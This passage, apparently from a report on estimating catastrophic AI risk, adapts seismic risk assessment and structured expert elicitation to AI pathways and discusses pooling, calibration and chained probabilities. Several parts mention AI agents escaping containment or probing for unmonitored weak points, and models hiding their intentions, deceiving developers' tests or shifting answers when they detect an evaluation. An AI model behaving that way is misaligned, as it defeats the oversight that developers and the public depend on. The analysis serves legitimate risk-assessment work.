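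Ignoring severity would give a much lower answer. Averaged over all 11.1 challenges, containment fails 1.5% of the time and society's defences would fail 0.27% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives 11.1 × 0.0153 × 0.0027, or about 0.0005 per year, which is less than a fifth of the correct total. The product is too low because the challenges that break containment tend to be the severe ones, which are also the hardest for society to stop. Once containment has failed, society's defences fail 1.5% of the time, not 0.27%.

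The company's own records could mislead it in a similar way. Over ten years it should expect about 1.7 containment failures, one from a minor challenge and only 0.2 from an extreme one. Most of its incident reports would therefore concern failures against minor challenges, which contribute 4% of the risk. It would also have a 37% chance of seeing no extreme challenge in that decade. Halving the chance that containment fails against minor challenges would lower the total risk from 0.0026 to 0.00255, whereas the same improvement against extreme challenges would lower it to 0.0016.

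The total also depends on where the scale stops. Suppose a fourth level occurs once in 100 years, and containment and society's defences each fail half the time against it. It would add 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 per year and almost double the total. Seismologists also have to set a maximum magnitude, but they have evidence about the size of faults, whereas the top of the scale for AI is much harder to find.

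### Where the analogy breaks down

Earthquake shaking can be measured as acceleration, in units that everyone accepts, but AI has no agreed scale of severity. A good scale would have to predict the failure of every barrier in the sequence. Even for earthquakes, a single number can be too little. Salmon and Whittaker give the example of a water tank whose anchors may break in fast shaking, while slow shaking makes the water slosh over the top, so the two failures call for different measures of the shaking's strength. An AI-assisted biological attack presents the same problem. A cleverly disguised request may severely test a chatbot's filter but make no difference to the health authorities who have to contain the outbreak. Analysts could use one scale for each barrier, but they would then need the frequency of every combination of levels, which means nine frequencies for just two scales with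 three levels each.

Unlike an earthquake, an AI agent might also look for weak points or wait until nobody is monitoring it. Suppose a company's network has ten entrances, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. An attack on one entrance chosen at random succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker who can quietly try all ten gets in about 40% of the time. Random tests can thus make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against an opponent who chooses where to attack.

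The number of routes to failure also has some effect in reactors. Seismic analysts often report only the weakest way a part can fail. When Salmon and Whittaker simulated a part with two ways of failing that were similar in strength and only weakly correlated, the weaker one alone accounted for 76% of the true failure frequency. Such shortcuts are less safe when someone deliberately searches for the weakest route.

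A more basic problem is that hazard and fragility are separate in seismic PRA but not in AI. Seismic hazard depends on the site and fragility on the plant, so seismologists and engineers can work independently. Budnitz and colleagues could estimate the Surry plant's risk at other sites by combining its fragility with those sites' hazard curves. Nobody can do this with an AI system, because the frequency of attacks depends partly on the strength of the defences. If a safeguard becomes twice as likely to fail and news of this doubles the number of attempts, the risk rises fourfold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, but they leave this link out of their model to keep the calculation manageable.

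Attackers' abilities and the defences against them also change together. A new AI model may give hobbyists the skills of a criminal gang, which moves challenges up the severity scale, while defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws. The release then changes both the hazard and the fragility, and could raise or lower the overall risk. An assessment that updates the attackers' abilities but keeps last year's defences will usually overestimate the risk, and one that updates only the defences will usually underestimate it.

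Finally, a yearly rate may not be stable enough to estimate. Seismologists have short records, but the underlying geology barely changes over centuries, so an earthquake from two centuries ago is still good evidence about the risk during a reactor's life. By contrast, the number of attempts by AI agents to escape their limits in a given year depends on that year's systems and monitoring. Some pathways have no challenges to count. For example, if people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, no single event corresponds to an earthquake. The event trees and conditional stages of ordinary PRA suit such pathways better than a hazard curve.

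### Adjustments and their costs

When rates change over time, the simplest fix is to estimate every input separately for each year. The analyst estimates the rate λᵢ(t) for each severity level i in year t, and the probability Fᵢ(t) that the whole sequence of barriers fails at that level. The yearly frequency is f(t) = Σᵢ λᵢ(t) Fᵢ(t), and the sum of these frequencies over all the years replaces λT in P = 1 − e^(−λT).

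In the invented example, constant rates give a 1.3% probability over five years. If extreme challenges double in frequency every year and nothing else changes, the yearly figures rise from 0.0026 to 0.0326, and the five-year probability becomes 6.3%. If society's defences also halve their failure rate against extreme challenges every year, the two trends cancel and the five-year probability is again 1.3%. Dating the inputs shows what the estimate assumes about how quickly challenges and defences change, but it does not help anyone forecast those changes. It also increases the number of inputs from nine for one year to 45 for five, and most of the additional ones are forecasts.

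Analysts can instead build a separate model for each level of AI capability. Holding capability fixed makes the rates and failure probabilities easier to think about, and both can reflect what attackers and defenders would do with a system at that level. Murray and colleagues' estimates have this form, since their experts judge most inputs, including the frequency of attacks, at several capability levels.

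The forecast is an average of the separate models' results, each weighted by the chance that systems of its level will be in use. Suppose the next generation of AI would raise the rate of extreme challenges tenfold, to one a year, without changing the other inputs. The frequency of catastrophe would then rise from 0.0026 to 0.0206 per year. If there is a 30% chance that this generation is in use throughout next year, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.0026 + 0.3 × 0.0206 = 0.008. A company deciding whether to release the new system should compare the two separate frequencies, because the weighted average already includes a guess about what the company will decide.

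Using a separate model for each capability level has its own drawbacks. In the example, three levels require 27 inputs, and the highest level may describe systems that nobody has built or tested. The cut-offs between levels are arbitrary. Defences also keep changing after a system's release, so each model must still specify the date it applies to.

Neither adjustment accounts for attackers who search for weak points. To include them, the fragility has to be estimated from tests in which skilled opponents can choose their route, learn from failures and try again. A developer could report the result in the seismic style, as the most severe level of attack at which it is 95% confident that the safeguard fails less than 5% of the time. Such tests take skilled people a long time, and their results become outdated when the model or its safeguards change. They also work only for barriers that someone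 can attack safely. A company can invite experts to break its containment, but nobody can run a realistic test of whether society would stop an extreme attack. In the invented example, that barrier's fragility is the 0.1 in the bottom row. If the true value were 0.3, the total would rise from 0.0026 to 0.0066 per year.

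## Getting probabilities from experts and combining them

People have to supply numbers such as the 0.1 for society's defences, and the way analysts get them can change the result enormously. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of disasters on the scale of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In one case, two sets of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured elicitation, the kind of formal procedure NRC's panels followed for NUREG-1150.

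The NRC adopted that procedure only after reviewers criticized the results of its first elicitation for NUREG-1150, in which its teams relied mainly on project staff and in-house experts, according to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*. The teams then started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. They trained these experts, interviewed them individually and recorded about 1,000 probability distributions. Reviewers viewed the second attempt much more favorably.

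### The steps of an elicitation

Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe the NUREG-1150 procedure as ten steps:

1. Select experts with a range of opinions.
2. Select the issues.
3. Write a statement of each issue.
4. Train the experts in giving probabilities.
5. Have each expert prepare an analysis.
6. Let the panel discuss the analyses.
7. Elicit each expert's probabilities.
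8. Recompose them, which means calculating the answer to a question from the parts the expert split it into.
9. Aggregate the answers of different experts.
10. Have the panel review the results.

NRC and the European Commission refined this procedure in a joint project on the consequences of radioactive releases. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) reports that the organisers gathered names from the literature and from other experts. Selection committees then chose 68 people, using criteria that included reputation, publications and a balance of viewpoints. An AI panel is harder to fill because few people know both AI and the field under threat, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both. Good general forecasters might replace some of these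 experts, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of a cyberattack.

The effort required limits how many issues a panel can cover. If a pathway has 12 inputs, and each expert gives four numbers per input at each of five levels of AI capability, each expert must give 240 numbers per round. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, an outside panel judged only the most important issues and project staff judged the others. Murray and colleagues save effort by not asking how AI changes a step that succeeds more than 85% of the time without it.

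Vague questions waste experts' effort. For example, "How likely are society's defences to fail?" leaves each expert to choose the attacker, the year and the meaning of failure. A better version is: "Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent has broken out of its developer's containment in an attempt of extreme severity, as defined in the attached note. What is the probability that it goes on to cause at least 40,000 deaths within a year?" To answer this, the expert has to imagine that containment has already failed and consider what that failure implies about the agent.

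Questions about AI capability need the same care. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, meaning that it succeeds at this task more than 90% of the time and usually fails at harder ones. They ask experts to infer what else the system could do, because an attacker would also use skills that the task doesn't test. Goossens and colleagues asked experts only about quantities that someone could in principle measure, not about the abstract parameters of a computer model. A panel of experts on AI could likewise estimate how many of 100 specified attacks would succeed, which is easier to picture than a "vulnerability coefficient".

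Experts also need base rates, the rates at which similar events have happened. If 6 of 80 comparable attacks succeeded without AI, 7.5% is a sensible starting estimate. Murray and colleagues give experts such figures along with incident reports and historical cases. To check whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, they secretly falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The test involved only one person, and large planted errors are easier to spot than small accidental ones. When experts all start from the same base rate, an error in it can push all their answers in the same direction.

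Training mostly addresses overconfidence. Experts might practise by giving 90% ranges for ten quantities and then looking up the answers. On average, one answer in ten should fall outside its range, so an expert who misses five learns to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues use simple exercises like this and also bring in superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to question the experts' reasoning.

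### Private estimates and discussion

In the joint project on radioactive releases, most panels met twice. After the first meeting, experts had six to ten weeks to prepare their answers with any model they liked. At the second, they explained their approaches to each other without revealing their numbers. Each expert then settled on final answers in a private interview with two people, one trained in probability and one who knew the subject. Keeping the numbers private protects experts from copying a confident colleague, but it can also hide that two of them have understood a question differently.

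The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", addresses this by asking experts for their estimates twice. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues present it mainly for conservation and natural resource management in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Experts first answer alone. The group then discusses the first estimates, everyone privately revises them, and the organisers combine the second set. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance that attackers get into a hospital's network and another gives 60%. The discussion may show that the second expert counted attackers whom the hospital removes within an hour. Correcting this improves the estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because moving towards 30% just to be polite would not improve it.

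*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested IDEA by asking 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then comparing their estimates with what happened. Pooled group answers almost always did better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. This supports using IDEA for events a few months away with plenty of background data, which are much easier to judge than an AI catastrophe.

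Seismologists use another process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). NRC staff cite the committee's 1997 guidance as a common example of structured elicitation. The committee was trying to explain why expert studies of the same region could disagree as much as the two sets of hazard curves for the eastern United States did. Under its process, experts evaluate all the credible data and models, including their rivals', instead of just defending their own. The most elaborate studies involve several workshops and a peer-review panel that follows the work from the start.

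| | NUREG-1150 | IDEA | SSHAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| When experts give numbers | After discussion | Before and after discussion | After workshops on the evidence |
| What they represent | Their own judgement | Their own judgement | The range of views that informed specialists could defend |
| Who combines the answers | Analysts, by formula | Analysts, by formula | An integrator, who takes responsibility for the result |

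SSHAC's approach is attractive for AI because rival camps would have to assess each other's evidence. But its integrator has a lot of influence, and seismologists agree much more on who counts as an informed specialist than AI researchers do.

Whichever process they choose, organisers should record each expert's reasons beside the numbers. A later analyst can then see that an estimate assumed, for example, that attackers had no access to a certain tool, and revise it once they gain access. Organisers should also show experts the results calculated from their answers, because someone whose answers imply a catastrophe every three years may realise that she misread a question.

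### Fitting a distribution to one expert's answers

For each input, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for confidence separately lets experts choose a range they can picture, and the format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Suppose an expert is estimating the probability that a criminal gang with a certain AI system gets into a hospital's network. She answers 5%, 30%, 10% and 80%. The analyst needs a smooth curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and the usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

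p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The beta distribution peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) and has a mean of α/(α + β). Placing the peak at the expert's best guess of 10% requires β = 9α − 8, so only α remains to be chosen. Setting α = 3 gives β = 19 and puts 89% of the probability between 5% and 30%, more than the 80% the expert assigned to that range. Setting α = 2 gives β = 10 and puts 79% there, which is close to her figure.

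The mean of this distribution is 2/12, or 16.7%. This is well above her best guess of 10% because her range extends further above 10% than below it. An analyst who used only her best guess would understate the expected probability by 40%.

For quantities that can exceed 1, such as the number of attackers or dollars of damage, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If its peak is m, its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. With a minimum of 10 gangs, a peak of 20 and a maximum of 90, the mean is 30.

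### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Analysts now have one distribution per expert and must decide how much weight to give each. Goossens and colleagues' project gave every expert equal weight, and the combined ranges were very wide. For one quantity, the rate at which deposited radioactive material gets back into the air, the upper end was more than 10,000 times the lower end. Wide ranges may reflect what a field doesn't know, but may also come from a few experts who are bad at giving probabilities.

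The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which tests how well calibrated experts are. Along with the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

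Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the actual shares over N questions. The gap between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. For large N, analysts calculate it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over the plausible range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

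Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | Almost none |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them. His calibration score is too low for any amount of precision to offset. The precise expert missed five answers in 20 instead of the expected two. That could easily be bad luck, so her narrower ranges still earn her a large share.

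Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* examined 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of these studies. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate the results, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage.

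Cross-validation removes this advantage by using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined forecast. When analysts used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. But the score multiplied accuracy by information, and equal weighting did better on accuracy alone. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its distributions were much narrower. Someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the wider ranges, since the worst error is to rule out a high probability that turns out to be right.

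The number of questions held back also matters. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that several other researchers have tried splitting the questions since his group published its database in 2008. If they hold back one question at a time, an expert who got that question badly wrong scores better without it and so gets more weight on the question where he is least reliable. Holding back many questions leaves too few to tell good experts from bad.

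Having few calibration questions is a problem for the model in general. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss three answers might have a calibration score of 0.31, and a fourth miss could cut it to 0.10, which would reduce her weight to about a third. Critics can also doubt that skill at the calibration questions carries over to the real ones, which is hard to check when nobody will learn the real answers for decades.

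### Which test questions could serve for AI

A useful AI question needs a definite answer that the experts can't look up, and it should call on the same knowledge as the real question. Some candidates are:

- the share of a new set of hacking tasks that an unreleased model solves
- the share of skilled attackers who get past a safeguard in a planned test
- the difference in success between people with and without AI in an experiment that has not yet reported
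- the number of ransomware attacks that security firms will record next quarter.

Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for the third kind of experiment before the results are known. Organisers could also score experts on their past forecasts of AI progress, though they would need to check what each person knew at the time.

These questions cover capabilities and common attacks fairly well, but they barely cover whether governments would contain an extreme attack or whether a future system would deceive its developer. An expert who understands benchmarks perfectly may have no special insight into either. Assessors could therefore use performance weights for the early, testable stages and show results for the later stages under several sets of weights. They would also need new questions for every panel, because experts will soon know the results for any current model.

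### Three ways of pooling

Pooling combines several experts' probabilities into one. A linear pool is a weighted average, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, with weights that add up to one. A geometric pool raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With two equally weighted experts, this gives the square root of the product of their probabilities. Performance weighting only changes the weights, so analysts can use it with either formula, although Cooke's model uses the linear one.

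Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and two experts each estimate the probability of the first stage and the probability of the second if the first happens. Expert A puts both probabilities at 0.8, and Expert B puts both at 0.1. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.64 for A and 0.01 for B.

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average the two products | (0.64 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.325 |
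| Average each stage, then multiply | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 |
| Geometric mean of the products | √(0.64 × 0.01) = 0.08 |
| Average the products, with weights of 25% for A and 75% for B | 0.1675 |

The answers differ by a factor of four even though the experts' estimates haven't changed. The linear average depends mostly on the higher estimate. If B gave each stage a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the linear average would stay close to 0.32, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008. If any expert answers zero, a geometric pool is zero whatever the others answer.

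Another defect of the plain geometric mean is that the resulting probabilities don't add up to one. It gives 0.08 for the probability that the catastrophe happens and √(0.36 × 0.99) = 0.60 for the probability that it doesn't. Dividing each by their sum fixes this and raises the 0.08 to 0.12, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

A linear average is suitable when the reader thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. A geometric mean is suitable when the experts understand the problem in the same way but differ in how they turn that understanding into numbers, because it treats their answers as noisy estimates of the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. The first situation is common for catastrophic risks, and a linear average has the advantage that one very low estimate can't cancel out a high one.

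### Keeping each expert's answers together

The 0.325 and the 0.2025 both come from linear averages, but only the first preserves what the experts believe, because it averages A's overall probability (0.64) with B's (0.01). Averaging each stage separately gives 0.2025, which is the average of four combinations: A's two answers (0.64), B's two answers (0.01), and two hybrids that take one answer from each expert and match neither expert's view (0.08 each).

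A's answers are probably both high for the same reason, such as a belief that AI systems will soon be very capable. The second stage also matters only if the first has happened, which A thought far more likely than B did. A reader who initially trusted them equally should, after seeing the first stage happen, give A a weight of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 8/9, and B a weight of 1/9. The second stage then has a probability of 8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.722. Multiplying this by 0.45, the average probability for the first stage, gives 0.325 again.

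The error grows with the number of stages. With five stages at the same probabilities, the average of the products is 0.164, while multiplying the stage averages gives 0.018. Multiplying the stage averages can also give too high a probability. If A gave 0.8 for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, and B gave the reverse, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08, but multiplying the stage averages would give 0.2025.

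Murray and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by picking one expert at random for each run and drawing every input from that person's distributions. This works only if every expert answers every question. Murray and colleagues keep the same group throughout a model, because estimating some inputs helps experts to estimate the others. NUREG-1150 had separate panels for separate subjects. If an AI assessment similarly asks virologists about one stage and security specialists about another, no expert will have answered every question, and the analysts will need another way to estimate how the stages depend on each other.

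### When experts disagree deeply

Pooling experts' probabilities is hardest to defend when they differ by a factor of hundreds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a case. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 in the "concerned" group were domain experts referred by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

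The sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

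The groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But answering one of the top questions would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants.

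Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. For a broader set of very bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

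This detail helps an assessor more than a pooled number would. If a catastrophe by 2100 requires AI of that general ability, the initial medians imply that, once such AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is roughly 28% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. More research on whether such AI is possible would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. Studying the later stages, and asking both groups the same conditional questions about them, would be more useful.

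The midpoint between the initial medians is about 12.5%, which is half the concerned group's median and 125 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean is 1.6%. Either could represent the view of an outsider who is unsure which group to trust, but neither is a position that the groups argued for. The midpoint also depends on the mix of people recruited. The institute recruited equal numbers from each group because it wanted to study disagreement, not to measure average expert opinion. If each person had held their group's median view, a panel of five concerned members and 17 sceptics would have averaged 5.8%.

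Counting the experts on each side is also doubtful because people who follow each other's opinions don't provide 11 independent pieces of evidence. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. An assessment can instead report each camp's result separately, show the stages on which they disagree, and state the weights behind any pooled figure. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests going further and reporting the strength of the evidence for and against a risk as two separate quantities.

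### Language models as estimators

Because experts are scarce and slow, some researchers have begun asking language models the same questions. Murray and colleagues first have the model analyse a benchmark task and work out what else a system that can solve it could do. The model then estimates a plausible range, checks itself for overconfidence and gives a probability with its reasons. They repeat this with five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and average the results. A team can rerun the process whenever a question changes, which a human panel would not agree to do.

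The first tests were encouraging. The model could estimate the difficulty of hacking tasks from their descriptions, and its estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers or the defenders stronger. Its estimates of AI's effect stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when based on results from two hacking benchmarks. They also closely followed the estimates of only one of two human expert groups, which shows how uncertain the human standard is. In a separate comparison, the model rated AI systems with top scores on one of the benchmarks as much less useful to real attackers than the human experts did.

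Most of these tests check consistency, and an estimator can be consistently wrong. The five profiles also aren't independent opinions, because the same model produces all of them. Suppose the errors of any two profiles have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five profiles then reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging 50 reduces it by 10%. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text. That text may include the published views of the experts whose answers serve as the test, so the models could agree with the experts partly because they are repeating those views.

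Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call circularity. An AI system that estimates AI risk is the same kind of system as the one it assesses, so it may share the weakness it is supposed to judge. More capable systems may also recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation and adjust their answers. A developer could train a model, even unintentionally, to be reassuring about the developer's own products. For these reasons, policymakers may distrust the estimates even when they are accurate.

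Jackson and colleagues still recommend using language models, with human oversight, because the realistic alternative for many inputs is no estimate at all. A model could estimate every input while human experts independently estimate a random sample, and analysts could then check whether the two sets of estimates differ systematically. Models could also collect base rates and suggest reasons that a panel has overlooked, which people can verify without trusting the model's probabilities.

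This kind of checking works best for technical steps in a cyberattack, where experiments can eventually show who was right, and worst for loss of control. If we ask an AI system how likely a similar, advanced system is to hide its intentions from its developer, we would expect a low estimate both if the risk is low and if the system we ask is hiding its own intentions.

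## Choosing the stages and handling dependence between them

Once experts have judged every stage of a pathway, analysts multiply the results to get a probability for the whole. They rely on the chain rule, which extends the two-event rule used in event trees to stages A₁ to Aₙ:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor must be the probability of a stage assuming all the earlier stages have happened. An unconditional probability can replace it only if the stage is equally likely whether or not the earlier stages happen.

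Suppose that three safeguards must all fail before a chatbot helps a terrorist, and that a fifth of developers are careless. A careless developer's safeguards each fail 60% of the time and a careful developer's 5% of the time, independently of one another. For a developer picked at random, each safeguard has a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16% chance of failing. Cubing this, which treats the three failures as independent even when we don't know the type of developer, gives a 0.4% chance that all three fail. But once the first safeguard has failed, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 20% to 75%. The second safeguard then has a 46% chance of failing, and if it does, the third has a 59% chance. The correct product is 0.16 × 0.46 × 0.59, or 4.3%, more than ten times higher.

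A chain can be much shorter than a list of every step in an attack. Murray and colleagues contrast their step-by-step models with a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that has only three factors: the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. The formula correctly conditions each later factor on the stage before it. Read literally, it covers only misuse, so an accident involving the same capability needs a separate calculation.

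### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get an answer that is far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His examples include Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing opinion of Trump, when he should have used the opinion he would hold after watching Trump get through the earlier ones. Even people who know they should do this find it difficult, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than seeing it happen.

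The number of stages also affects the estimate, because people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. An expert who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-stage pathway a probability above 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if the outcome is nearly certain. A sceptic can therefore make a likely outcome look unlikely by adding stages.

Finally, Yudkowsky complains that chains leave out alternative routes. Suppose that an attack requires a powerful model, that criminals have a 10% chance of stealing one, and that the attack then succeeds half the time. The chance of a successful attack by this route is 5%. But if the theft fails, there may still be a 20% chance that someone publishes an equally powerful model. That route adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9%, so the total is 14%. The chain missed the second route because it used "criminals steal the model" as a stage, when the attack only required them to obtain one.

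Yudkowsky also named a post by Jeff Kaufman as an especially bad case. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of a series of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He saw no other route likely enough to count, since he put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%. He accepts that it is hard to update far enough on imagined events and sees this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He also admits a mistake in his first version, where several catch-all categories added up to a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons".

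Kaufman still thinks that stages usually help. His evidence is that businesses predict how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, much more accurately when they estimate each step separately. This comparison makes staged models of AI catastrophe look more reliable than they are, because a business can count how many people get through each step.

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either a factor is wrong or a route to catastrophe is missing. The remedy is to condition each factor properly on the earlier stages and add any missing route. An expert who gives only an overall probability can make the same mistakes, but nobody can find them because the steps aren't shown. This matters for arguments such as Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Organisers can help experts condition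 by asking them to explain how the earlier stages came about before they estimate the next one. An expert who has just explained why a developer's tests missed a model's deception will probably also have less faith in that developer's monitoring.

The same arithmetic can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Some developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a case needs 20 claims to hold and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the case has only an 82% chance of holding. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods for combining such claims often rely on a doubtful assumption of independence. If all the claims depend on the same well-tested fact, the chance that they all hold could be close to 99%.

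### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have tested whether decomposition improves estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, hypothesised that estimating a quantity by multiplying its parts helps only when the quantity is extreme and people are very unsure of it. When they reanalysed two published studies, decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems that met both conditions but not on six that didn't. They then ran experiments in which, according to the paper's abstract, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. The results again supported the hypothesis.

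The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain and may be extreme, so the finding is encouraging. But it concerns quantities with known answers, whose parts can be multiplied without imagining that an earlier stage has happened.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* comes closer to that task. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, sometimes directly and sometimes by way of a related event. To estimate the probability of A by way of a related event B, a student judges how likely B is, how likely A is if B is true, and how likely A is if B is false. If the answers are 30%, 50% and 10%, the probability of A is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. The indirect estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and they changed less when students repeated the questionnaire. This method includes the cases where A is true but B is false, which a simple chain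 of stages omits.

Whether splitting an estimate into stages makes it more accurate depends partly on random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives the random error of a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its components. As a simplified example, suppose an expert's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, while her estimates of four stages are each wrong by a factor of two. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. If a shared cause pushes them all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16, which is worse than the direct estimate.

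Splitting an event into alternatives, called unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the causes separately, giving averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Naming the alternatives reminds people of cases they would have overlooked. Here it brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the true figure, which is more than 90%. But unpacking also raised the estimates for unnatural deaths, which were already too high.

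*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, argues that slightly overestimating each of many alternative routes can make the total much too high. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Estimating each at 2% raises the total to about 18%. A typical assessment of AI risk contains both long chains of stages, which tend to push the estimate down, and long lists of routes, which tend to push it up, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

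### Where to divide the pathway

These findings favour a moderate number of stages. Splitting a stage is useful where the relevant evidence or expertise changes, for example between "the model gives correct instructions", which a laboratory can test, and "the group acquires the materials", which a police specialist may understand better. If the same person would judge both parts from the same general impression, splitting them adds work and another chance to misjudge a conditional probability. Conditional probabilities are also easier to judge when the stages are in the order they would happen, although the chain rule works in any order.

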